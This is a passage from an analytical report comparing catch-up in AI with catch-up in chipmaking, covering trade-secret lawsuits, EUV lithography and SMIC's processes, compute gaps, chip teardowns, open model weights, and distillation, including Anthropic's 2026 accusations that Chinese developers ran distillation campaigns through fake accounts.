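AI companies increasingly sue over departing staff. These companies compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their methods, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost the main case about training methods. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, which had hired several of its staff. It alleged that two engineers had taken confidential material, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they accepted jobs at OpenAI. One of them, Xuechen Li, had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account.

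Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that she dismissed it because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI itself did. Her decision did not depend on whether the engineers had taken anything. Li had never started work at OpenAI. xAI had won an order that kept him out until it could confirm that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The order protected xAI's secrets, but it also made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used them.

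xAI's second attempt concerned a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*, xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to know how it had developed Grok 4, which was strong in reasoning and reinforcement learning. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, finding that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026).

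California law makes it easy for employees to take their knowledge to a new employer. Some American states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California's courts reject that argument because accepting it would effectively ban the employee from joining a competitor, and the state has a strong policy against such bans. In Taiwan, by contrast, TSMC persuaded the courts to keep Liang out of Samsung for a time. Several of the leading American AI developers are in California, so a researcher there can usually take the judgement built up over a career to a rival, provided they don't take any files.

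A company that can show theft may still struggle to prove that a rival used what was stolen. TSMC could give a court an expert comparison of its chips' structure with Samsung's, but Beck Reed Riden points out that a piece of code or a training method is hard to trace in a finished AI model, and that even the model's developers don't fully understand how it works.

Courts sometimes accept suspiciously fast development as evidence that a company used another's trade secrets. In 2019 the self-driving company WeRide won an injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide to join it, and an expert testified that it could not have developed the technology independently in that time. The same argument would be weak for a method like reasoning. If Anthropic did reimplement it in two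 weeks from public information, another company could plausibly do so in ten weeks without using trade secrets.

Apple has had more success so far in a case about hardware. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former employees had taken information about product designs, manufacturing and suppliers to help OpenAI build consumer devices. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations and has accused a former employee of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). Because the case is about hardware, it won't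 settle how much a stolen training method is worth.

### What a follower still has to do

Epoch AI has doubts about followers with little compute, partly because spillovers also benefit the leaders. DeepSeek published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the leaders could use them too. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but many others have moved from universities, which have little compute, to the companies with the most.

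A developer that copies all of a leader's methods will still trail if it has less compute. Suppose a developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A leader with 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 2 has 20 units of effective compute, and a follower with 1 unit and an efficiency of 1 has 1. If the follower copies all of the leader's methods, its effective compute rises to 2, and the gap shrinks from twentyfold to tenfold. To narrow it further without more compute, the follower has to find better methods of its own and keep the leader from copying them.

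Research on other industries also suggests that spillovers are too small to close such a gap. Epoch AI cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. It acknowledges that market value isn't directly comparable with compute.

A follower also has to find out which of the methods it hears about work on its own models, and then train a model with them. Anthropic may have had the reasoning technique working two weeks after o1's announcement, but it did not introduce extended thinking in Claude until February 2025, more than five months after the announcement. Anthropic may have chosen some of that delay, but a company with far less compute would probably have needed longer.

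## Access to lithography machines and to AI chips

SMIC's engineers needed an EUV lithography machine to finish developing 5nm and 3nm processes, but export rules stopped the company from buying one. AI companies can face a similar shortage of chips, caused partly by the shortage of lithography machines, but they have more ways to work around it.

### How an EUV machine works

The Rayleigh criterion, which ASML uses to explain its optics, sets a limit on how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print. In terms of pitch, the distance from one line to the next, it is

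smallest pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, have an NA of 1.35, so at 193 nm their limit is about 71 nm. A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but at 13.5 nm its limit is about 20 nm. Real processes stay somewhat above both limits.

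EUV light is hard to produce, and most of it is lost inside the machine. ASML describes a generator that shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Frontier | Winston (2026), in *ASML*, counts about eleven reflections, with each mirror returning at most 70 percent of the light. No more than about 2 percent can survive all eleven, so the source has to be extremely powerful.

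### Why ASML is the only supplier

ASML started its EUV programme in 1997, and its head of technology, Jos Benschop, once predicted volume production by 2006, but it came 13 years later than that. Hofman (2022) explains the delay in *Making EUV*, the company's own history. ASML shipped prototypes to two research centres in 2006 and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. The German company Zeiss solved the optics, which everyone had expected to be the hardest part, but the light source then delayed the project for years. The breakthrough was a 250-watt source, which was powerful enough to process 125 wafers an hour.

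Chipmakers also had to learn how to use the machines. They needed new masks, light-sensitive chemicals and design software, and a change to one often affected the others. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for ASML's research and took stakes in the company. The first product with chips made with EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

A competitor would have to rebuild ASML's supply chain as well as its machine. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, counts 5,100 suppliers, and more than 100,000 components in each machine. ASML's contracts stop its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, the American company that developed the light source. Nikon and Canon, ASML's older rivals, never got EUV to work reliably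 and profitably at scale.

TechRepublic's *Inside China's ‘Manhattan Project’* puts the price of an EUV machine at about $250 million. A chipmaker still needs its own process know-how to profit from the machine, as some owners have found.

### What the export rules cover

In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. The US also restricted Huawei's access to American technology that year. In 2022 it extended its controls to China's whole chip industry (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

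The rules on DUV came later and are looser. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. Successive restrictions have since blocked many of the advanced models and limited which Chinese fabs can buy the others. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would block an immersion model that China can still get. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7nm chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions.

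### Several steps instead of one

Multi-patterning lets a fab make lines closer together than its DUV machine can print in a single exposure. In the most common method, the fab prints lines farther apart than it needs, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines. This leaves two strips of film for each line, at half the original pitch. Repeating the process gives a quarter of the original pitch. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the strips into useful shapes.

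This explains why costs jump at certain pitches. A layer with a 40 nm pitch needs a starting pattern of 80 nm, which a DUV machine can only just print. A layer at 32.5 nm would need a starting pattern of 65 nm, which is below the machine's 71 nm limit, so the fab has to start at 130 nm and halve the pitch twice.

Each extra step takes time and can spoil chips. Suppose a DUV process needs 30 more critical steps than an EUV process, and each one keeps 99 percent of the chips. Only 74 percent survive all 30. If the yield would otherwise have been 80 percent, it falls to 59 percent, and each good chip costs 35 percent more before the fab pays for the extra work. If the fab can raise the yield of each extra step to 99.9 percent, however, 97 percent of the chips survive, so the penalty for lacking EUV depends heavily on know-how.

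Multi-patterning also uses up machine time. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a fab's lithography machines can handle only a third as many wafers for that layer. This matters more for SMIC than for TSMC, because SMIC can't freely buy more machines.

Multi-patterning was still profitable for TSMC at 7nm, but the penalty grows as features shrink. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss thinks multi-patterning with low yields is not a viable long-term approach for China. His company makes the mirrors for EUV machines, so he has an interest in saying this, but the way losses compound supports his view.

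### What SMIC made without EUV

SMIC has taken DUV further than many people expected. It used N+3, its most advanced process in the first half of 2026, to make the Kirin 9030, a phone processor designed by Huawei. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis took the chip apart and compared it with one made on TSMC's N6. Both N+3 and N6 are refinements of a 7nm process. The table adds the paper's figures for 18A, Intel's much newer process.

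| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest metal pitch in a shipped chip | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | 36 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million | about 184 million |
| Uses EUV | No | Yes | Yes |

SMIC's metal pitch is smaller than Intel's in the lowest layer of wiring, which connects transistors within a small block, but this does not mean that SMIC has overtaken Intel. Intel's process can make that layer at 32 nm, but Intel has less need to pack those wires tightly because 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals at the front.

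Density is a fairer comparison. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 38 percent below the densest version of 18A. The base of that percentage is 18A, so an N+3 chip has 38 percent fewer transistors in the same area. With N+3 as the base, 18A has about 61 percent more. (The 18A density in the table follows from the 38 percent.)

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier from its own teardown, finding N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis and TechInsights compete for the same customers, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible. By SemiAnalysis's numbers, N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5nm process.

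SMIC's match with N6 is still impressive and a sign of process skill. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* notes that N6 uses EUV for several layers. SMIC compensated for not using EUV partly by halving the pitch twice on its tightest wiring, where N6 seems to need only one halving. It also saved space by putting electrical contacts directly on top of the active part of the transistor, which N6 doesn't do. Its fins, the upright channels in the transistors, were taller and narrower than TSMC's.

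The chip performs like those in the best Android phones of three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses, but the two effects can't be fully separated using the teardown. The teardown also can't measure yield, so SMIC's cost per working chip remains unknown.

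SemiAnalysis also outlined how SMIC might develop its next two processes. The first, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5nm, but at least one more wiring layer would probably need two halvings. The second might reach the density of a faster but less compact version of 18A by moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. Each change is plausible alone, but together they would add cost and leave less room for error.

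### Huawei's alternative

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told foreign reporters on 29 September 2026 that EUV machines are key to making advanced chips, and that China is still developing them and relies on DUV for now. Huawei published a summary on 6 October, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). Yu's admission is stronger evidence that the lack of EUV machines matters than an outside analyst's opinion would be, because Huawei usually has good reason to play down the effect of sanctions.

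Huawei's answer to China's lack of EUV lithography machines is LogicFolding, which splits a block of circuits across two or more bonded layers of silicon to shorten the distance signals travel. Huawei introduced it commercially in October in the Kirin 9050 Pro, the chip used in its most expensive Mate 90 phones. The company expects to reach the transistor density of a 1.4nm process by 2031, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

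That target is misleading as a comparison between processes because Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to a stacked AI chip that AMD plans for 2026, with layers made on TSMC's 2nm and 3nm processes. They got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei's goal for 2031 is 295 million. Stacking helps Huawei, but companies with better processes can also stack layers.

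### China's own lithography machines

China has begun to make immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai that planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines with about 130 from ASML. China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

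China is much further from making its own EUV machines. A government project in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. When Reuters revealed the project that December, the prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic (TrendForce, 2025).

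In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source built mostly from Chinese parts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as just over 15 watts. If throughput rose in proportion to power, a machine that processes 125 wafers an hour with 250 watts would process seven or eight with 15. Langdao Silex hopes to commercialise the source in three to five years, but it would be only one part of a machine. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China announced a DUV machine some years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

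The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China might reach commercial 5nm production with its own EUV machines. It judged the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Commercial 5nm production followed 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, and the same interval from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, based on when each country's industry began work on EUV, gives 2038 to 2044. For immersion DUV machines good enough for 7nm production, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

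These dates don't necessarily conflict with the government's. A prototype can make a few working chips years before anyone can run a factory with such machines. But the forecast rests on one company's experience, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works and that tin is a better fuel than xenon, which ASML tried first. It can also hire people who have done the work before, and sources in the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them.

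ASML could test its machines in the world's best fabs. Chinese chipmakers have less experience to offer toolmakers, and they have avoided Chinese lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, which give better yields. Chinese toolmakers improve slowly because they have few wafers to learn from. A country that lacks the machines therefore has to learn by trial and error in toolmaking as well as in chipmaking.

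### Compute as equipment

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more.

The shortage probably harms experiments most. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. A follower with a tenth of OpenAI's total could therefore just about match those runs, but only if somebody gave it the finished recipes, and it would have no compute left to develop the next ones. If it instead used 20 percent of its compute for final runs and the rest for experiments, its final runs would get a fifth as much compute as OpenAI's and its experiments less than a tenth as much.

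Followers could try to make up for having less compute with better ideas. Scarcity gives them a reason to look for efficient methods, and they lose less if a risky training run fails. DeepSeek's inventions show that a company with modest compute can do important research. But Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Larger companies can test more ideas at a realistic scale.

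Epoch AI thinks distillation might narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold, but it doubts that greater efficiency can close the gap. It admits that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this conclusion. The argument is also specific to a tenfold gap, and a follower with a third of the leader's compute would need much less help from copying and distillation.

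SMIC could not buy an EUV machine at any price, but MiniMax could have rented more compute if it had had more money. Part of the compute gap between MiniMax and Anthropic is due to funding rather than restricted access, because investors and customers have given Anthropic far more to spend.

### Renting, smuggling and using weaker chips

A Chinese developer that can't buy the best AI chips can rent them from a data centre abroad. In October 2026 ChinaTechNews reported that the Chinese company Tencent had secured a $7 billion cloud deal with the American company Oracle for access to AI chips. That is about 50 times what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year, although the deal may last for several years and cover more than research. Rented chips are as good as owned ones for training, and the developer keeps the model's weights when the contract ends.

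Huawei once rented access to EUV in much the same way. It never owned an EUV machine, but it ordered chips from TSMC, which did. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process. The United States ended that arrangement in 2020. Renting is therefore possible in both industries. The difference is largely that governments have closed this route for EUV and left it partly open for AI chips, though they could close that too.

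A more basic difference is that AI chips are easier to smuggle than EUV machines. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, and Nvidia sells millions of them. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tons, and ASML expected to ship about 60 of its bestselling model in 2026, according to a Reuters report that SemiWiki reproduced. Some AI chips do seem to be smuggled, though how many is uncertain. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that Taiwan had detained an Nvidia employee in an investigation into smuggling to China.

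A developer can also use a larger number of weaker chips. If a Chinese chip does a quarter as many operations per second as the leading chip, and the larger cluster loses 20 percent of its time to coordination, five Chinese chips do the work of one leading chip. The trained model can be just as good, but the developer pays for more electricity and networking. If each chip fails as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run did, interruptions also come five times as often.

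Doubling the number of weak AI chips nearly doubles the compute, but adding DUV machines lets a fab process more wafers without printing finer lines. To get finer lines, the fab has to add steps to every wafer, and the losses compound. In the earlier illustration, 30 extra steps left 74 percent of the chips, and 60 would leave 55 percent. N+3 shows that DUV can replace EUV up to a point, but no number of DUV machines can do so at the same cost.

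A fab needs machines that are both precise and fast, whereas AI developers can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. CSIS describes a Chinese electron-beam machine, Xizhi, that can reportedly draw lines 8 nm wide. It draws a pattern point by point, while a lithography machine projects the whole pattern at once, so Xizhi is useful for research and for making masks but far too slow for mass production.

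A developer loses some know-how when it switches to weaker chips. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, partly because Nvidia's software is much more mature. A team that changes chips has to rewrite and debug code that already worked, and it runs into faults that Nvidia users solved long ago.

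### From SMIC's fabs to AI training

China's supply of compute depends partly on SMIC, which makes many of the country's AI chips. The connection is easiest to see as a product:

compute per wafer = chips per wafer × yield × speed of each chip

AI chips are large, so their yield is very sensitive to defects. Suppose a wafer holds 90 chips of 6 cm² each. With the simple yield formula, a fab with a defect density of 0.1 per cm² gets about 49 good chips, and a fab with a density of 0.3 gets about 15. If the second fab's chips are also a third as fast, because their transistors are larger and use more power, that fab gets about a tenth as much compute from each wafer as the first. These values are invented, since SMIC doesn't publish its own, but they show how moderate handicaps in yield and speed can multiply into a large one.

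Designers can recover some of the loss by joining smaller chips with advanced packaging, as TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests. In the example, the second fab could make 180 chips of 3 cm², of which about 73 would work. If the fab tests the chips before joining them and the packaging spoils none, it gets 36 pairs, more than twice the original 15. That is still fewer than the better fab gets from its large chips.

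The number of wafers matters too, and it depends on how many DUV machines SMIC has and how many exposures each wafer needs. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, set a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the target will test whether SMIC's N+2 process can sustain much larger volumes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the government's direction. This could spread the know-how to more fabs, but they would still need lithography machines.

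Better yields at SMIC would not be enough, because an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to supply data quickly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified this memory as the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. While it remains scarce, extra processors from SMIC may have to wait for it. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging as another constraint. Memory is also made in fabs, so a shortage of it is partly a shortage of fabrication know-how and equipment. CEIAS puts China's leading memory maker, CXMT, three to four years behind the leaders.

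CEIAS estimates that China's best AI chips are closer on paper to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to its current products. Huawei plans to improve its chips, but Nvidia can use the same design techniques with denser processes. In a separate report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030. Nvidia's first chip with stacked logic should arrive two years earlier and use a 1.6nm-class process. Epoch AI thinks China will not close the gap this decade even if Huawei and the memory makers meet their schedules.

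Fabrication know-how therefore resembles AI leads and also helps cause some of them. It can't explain why one American developer is ahead of another, since they all depend mainly on chips from TSMC. SMIC's yields also didn't directly cause most of the gap between Anthropic and the Chinese developers in 2025. Money and the rules on buying finished chips probably mattered more, but those rules are effective because of SMIC's limits. If SMIC could make AI chips as well, as cheaply and in as large numbers as TSMC, and China had the memory to go with them, a ban on buying Nvidia's chips would have little effect on Chinese developers beyond making them change their software.

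## Copying from the finished product: chip teardowns, model weights and distillation

Export rules can stop a follower from buying chipmaking machines, but anyone can buy a phone, and almost anyone can send questions to a commercial AI model. A company that takes apart the phone's processor learns its structure but not how to make it, while one that saves enough of the model's answers can train its own model on them.

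### What a teardown reveals

To take a chip apart, analysts remove it from its package, photograph the circuits and cut thin slices to examine under an electron microscope. When Ahmad and Wagner did this to Huawei's Kirin 9030, they made cuts across the transistors' fins and across the gates. They also used X-ray analysis to identify the elements in a slice. One cut had landed on the memory beside the graphics processor, and the slice seemed to show a very odd processor design until the X-ray analysis revealed the mistake.

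Measurements can also reveal some of the manufacturing steps. The chip's fins sit on a grid of about 32 nm, too fine for a DUV machine to print directly. A single starting pattern with a 128 nm pitch, halved twice, explains the fin arrangement in both the processor cores and the memory. An unusual starting pattern with two different pitches could also have produced the spacing in the cores, but it doesn't explain the memory's more complex arrangement as well.

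TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further with the same chip, reconstructing the process sequence, the full set of masks and the type of lithography used for each layer. So a good laboratory can recover part of the order of steps as well as the dimensions and materials. Ahmad and Wagner were more cautious about lithography. They could tell whether SMIC or TSMC had halved a pitch once or twice, but not which wavelength of light had printed the layer.

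### What leaves no trace in the chip

Much of what a fab needs to know isn't visible in the finished chip. The fab washes away the resist and removes the temporary lines it used for multi-patterning, so analysts have to infer them from what is left. They can measure a film's thickness, but many combinations of gas flow, temperature and time could produce it, and only some of those may do so reliably on thousands of wafers.

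Tolerances are just as hard to recover. A rival that measures a wire at 24 nm can't tell whether 23 nm would also have worked. It could cut up many chips to see how much the width varies, but it would be measuring only chips that had passed the fab's tests. The fab keeps or scraps the chips that fail, and its own engineers study those failures to raise yield. For the same reason, a rival can't work out the yield from the chips it buys.

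Good guesses don't help much when a process needs many of them. Suppose a rival has to infer 50 settings and has a 90 percent chance of getting each one close enough. The chance of getting all 50 right is about 0.5 percent, so the rival would almost certainly have to run trial wafers to find the mistakes.

A teardown is still useful to a company that already runs a similar process. It shows which structures another fab has mass-produced, so engineers know what to aim for, but they have to work out for themselves how to make those structures reliably.

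### Copying the weights

A model's weights are the working product. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion weights, which take up about 1 terabyte at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and the copy performs as well as the original. A chipmaker that stole the complete design of a rival's processor would still need a fab to produce it.

A file of model weights does not include the training data, the training code or a record of failed experiments. Someone who obtains the file can't simply work backwards from it to find out how the model was trained, and may have no idea how to train a better one from scratch.

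But anyone with a copy of the weights can train it further. In early 2025, DeepSeek took several Qwen2.5 models, whose weights Alibaba had released, and trained them to reason. A follower can therefore avoid the cost of pretraining and switch to a better starting model whenever someone releases one.

Developers often change their minds about releasing weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but the company later backed away from that strategy. Baidu, a Chinese search company, moved towards openness when it released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success.

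OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. A rival can't download the weights, but it can collect the models' outputs.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developer gets only text, and *SODA* (2026) sets out the usual method. The developer

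1. writes a large set of prompts that cover the skills it wants;
2. sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it;
3. removes bad answers, for example by checking mathematical results or running code, or by asking another model to grade them;
4. trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

The last step minimises

L = −(1/N) × Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

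where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, N is the number of pairs, and q is the probability that the student gives to that answer. If the student gives a probability of 0.2 to the teacher's next word, that word adds 1.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.2. The student's developer doesn't need to know the teacher's architecture, data or training recipe.

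Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigned to every possible next word. If the teacher assigns 60 percent to one word and 35 percent to another, a transcript shows only the word that was selected. A company with the teacher's weights can get all the probabilities, so its student can learn more from each example than an outsider's can.

A model's owner can also distil it while it is still being trained. Epoch AI describes how Meta trained some Llama 4 models this way alongside a much larger one, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the larger one. An outsider who sends prompts to a finished model would find this very hard to imitate. Leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, so the technique helps them as well as followers.

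### How much the student learns

The best-known measurement comes from DeepSeek, which trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
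|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student came close to R1 on all three tests. The 1.5B student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on the others. GPQA has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. The 1.5B student scored only about 9 points above that, while R1 scored more than 46 points above.

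These results are from early 2025, and R1 is no longer near the frontier. The student models had also gained a lot of ability from Alibaba's training before DeepSeek trained them, so their scores are not due entirely to R1.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested newer teachers with a weaker student, Llama-3.2-3B. It compared training the student on the teachers' worked reasoning with training it on questions and answers alone.

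| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning helped greatly on the easy problems. On the harder ones, it added only 1 to 5 points to the student's score from training on answers alone. The paper describes this as the same pattern on both tests, but the gain on the harder problems is so much smaller that it looks more like evidence of a limit. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 84 percent on MATH with half as many parameters, so the limit probably depends on what the student already knew, how much data it received and its size.

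### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves a follower. Based on GPQA scores, models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than they would have without it, but based on MATH scores, they needed at least hundreds of times less. Such a large difference suggests that a single test is a poor measure of a model's general ability.

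Two broader comparisons gave smaller savings. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Judging by how fast they run, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

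Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The estimate is rough because using fewer tokens and parameters doesn't translate neatly into using less compute. If distillation saved a factor of four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could work as if it had 40 percent, but only when matching models that the leader already sells.

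Epoch AI also thinks students may look better on tests than they are in general use. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who points out that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many environments. When a student's mistakes differ from the teacher's, copying the teacher's successful answers gives it little practice in recovering from its own. The follower therefore has to build environments and run the training, though it can start from a much better model.

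Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disputes how narrow the gains are. It argues that a student that picks up a teacher's general reasoning can improve at tasks the copied exchanges barely touched, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking. It gives no measurements from this research, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is. The two views are partly compatible, because reasoning may carry over to new subjects better than factual knowledge does.

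### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used services that resell access. The prompts concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

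In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September, Anthropic also accused Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, bringing the total to seven companies, and published much larger counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
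|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
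| SenseTime | not accused | no count | |

The totals are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000, even though Moonshot's total is larger.

Not every exchange was a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It apparently used Claude as a substitute for its own product as well as a source of training data.

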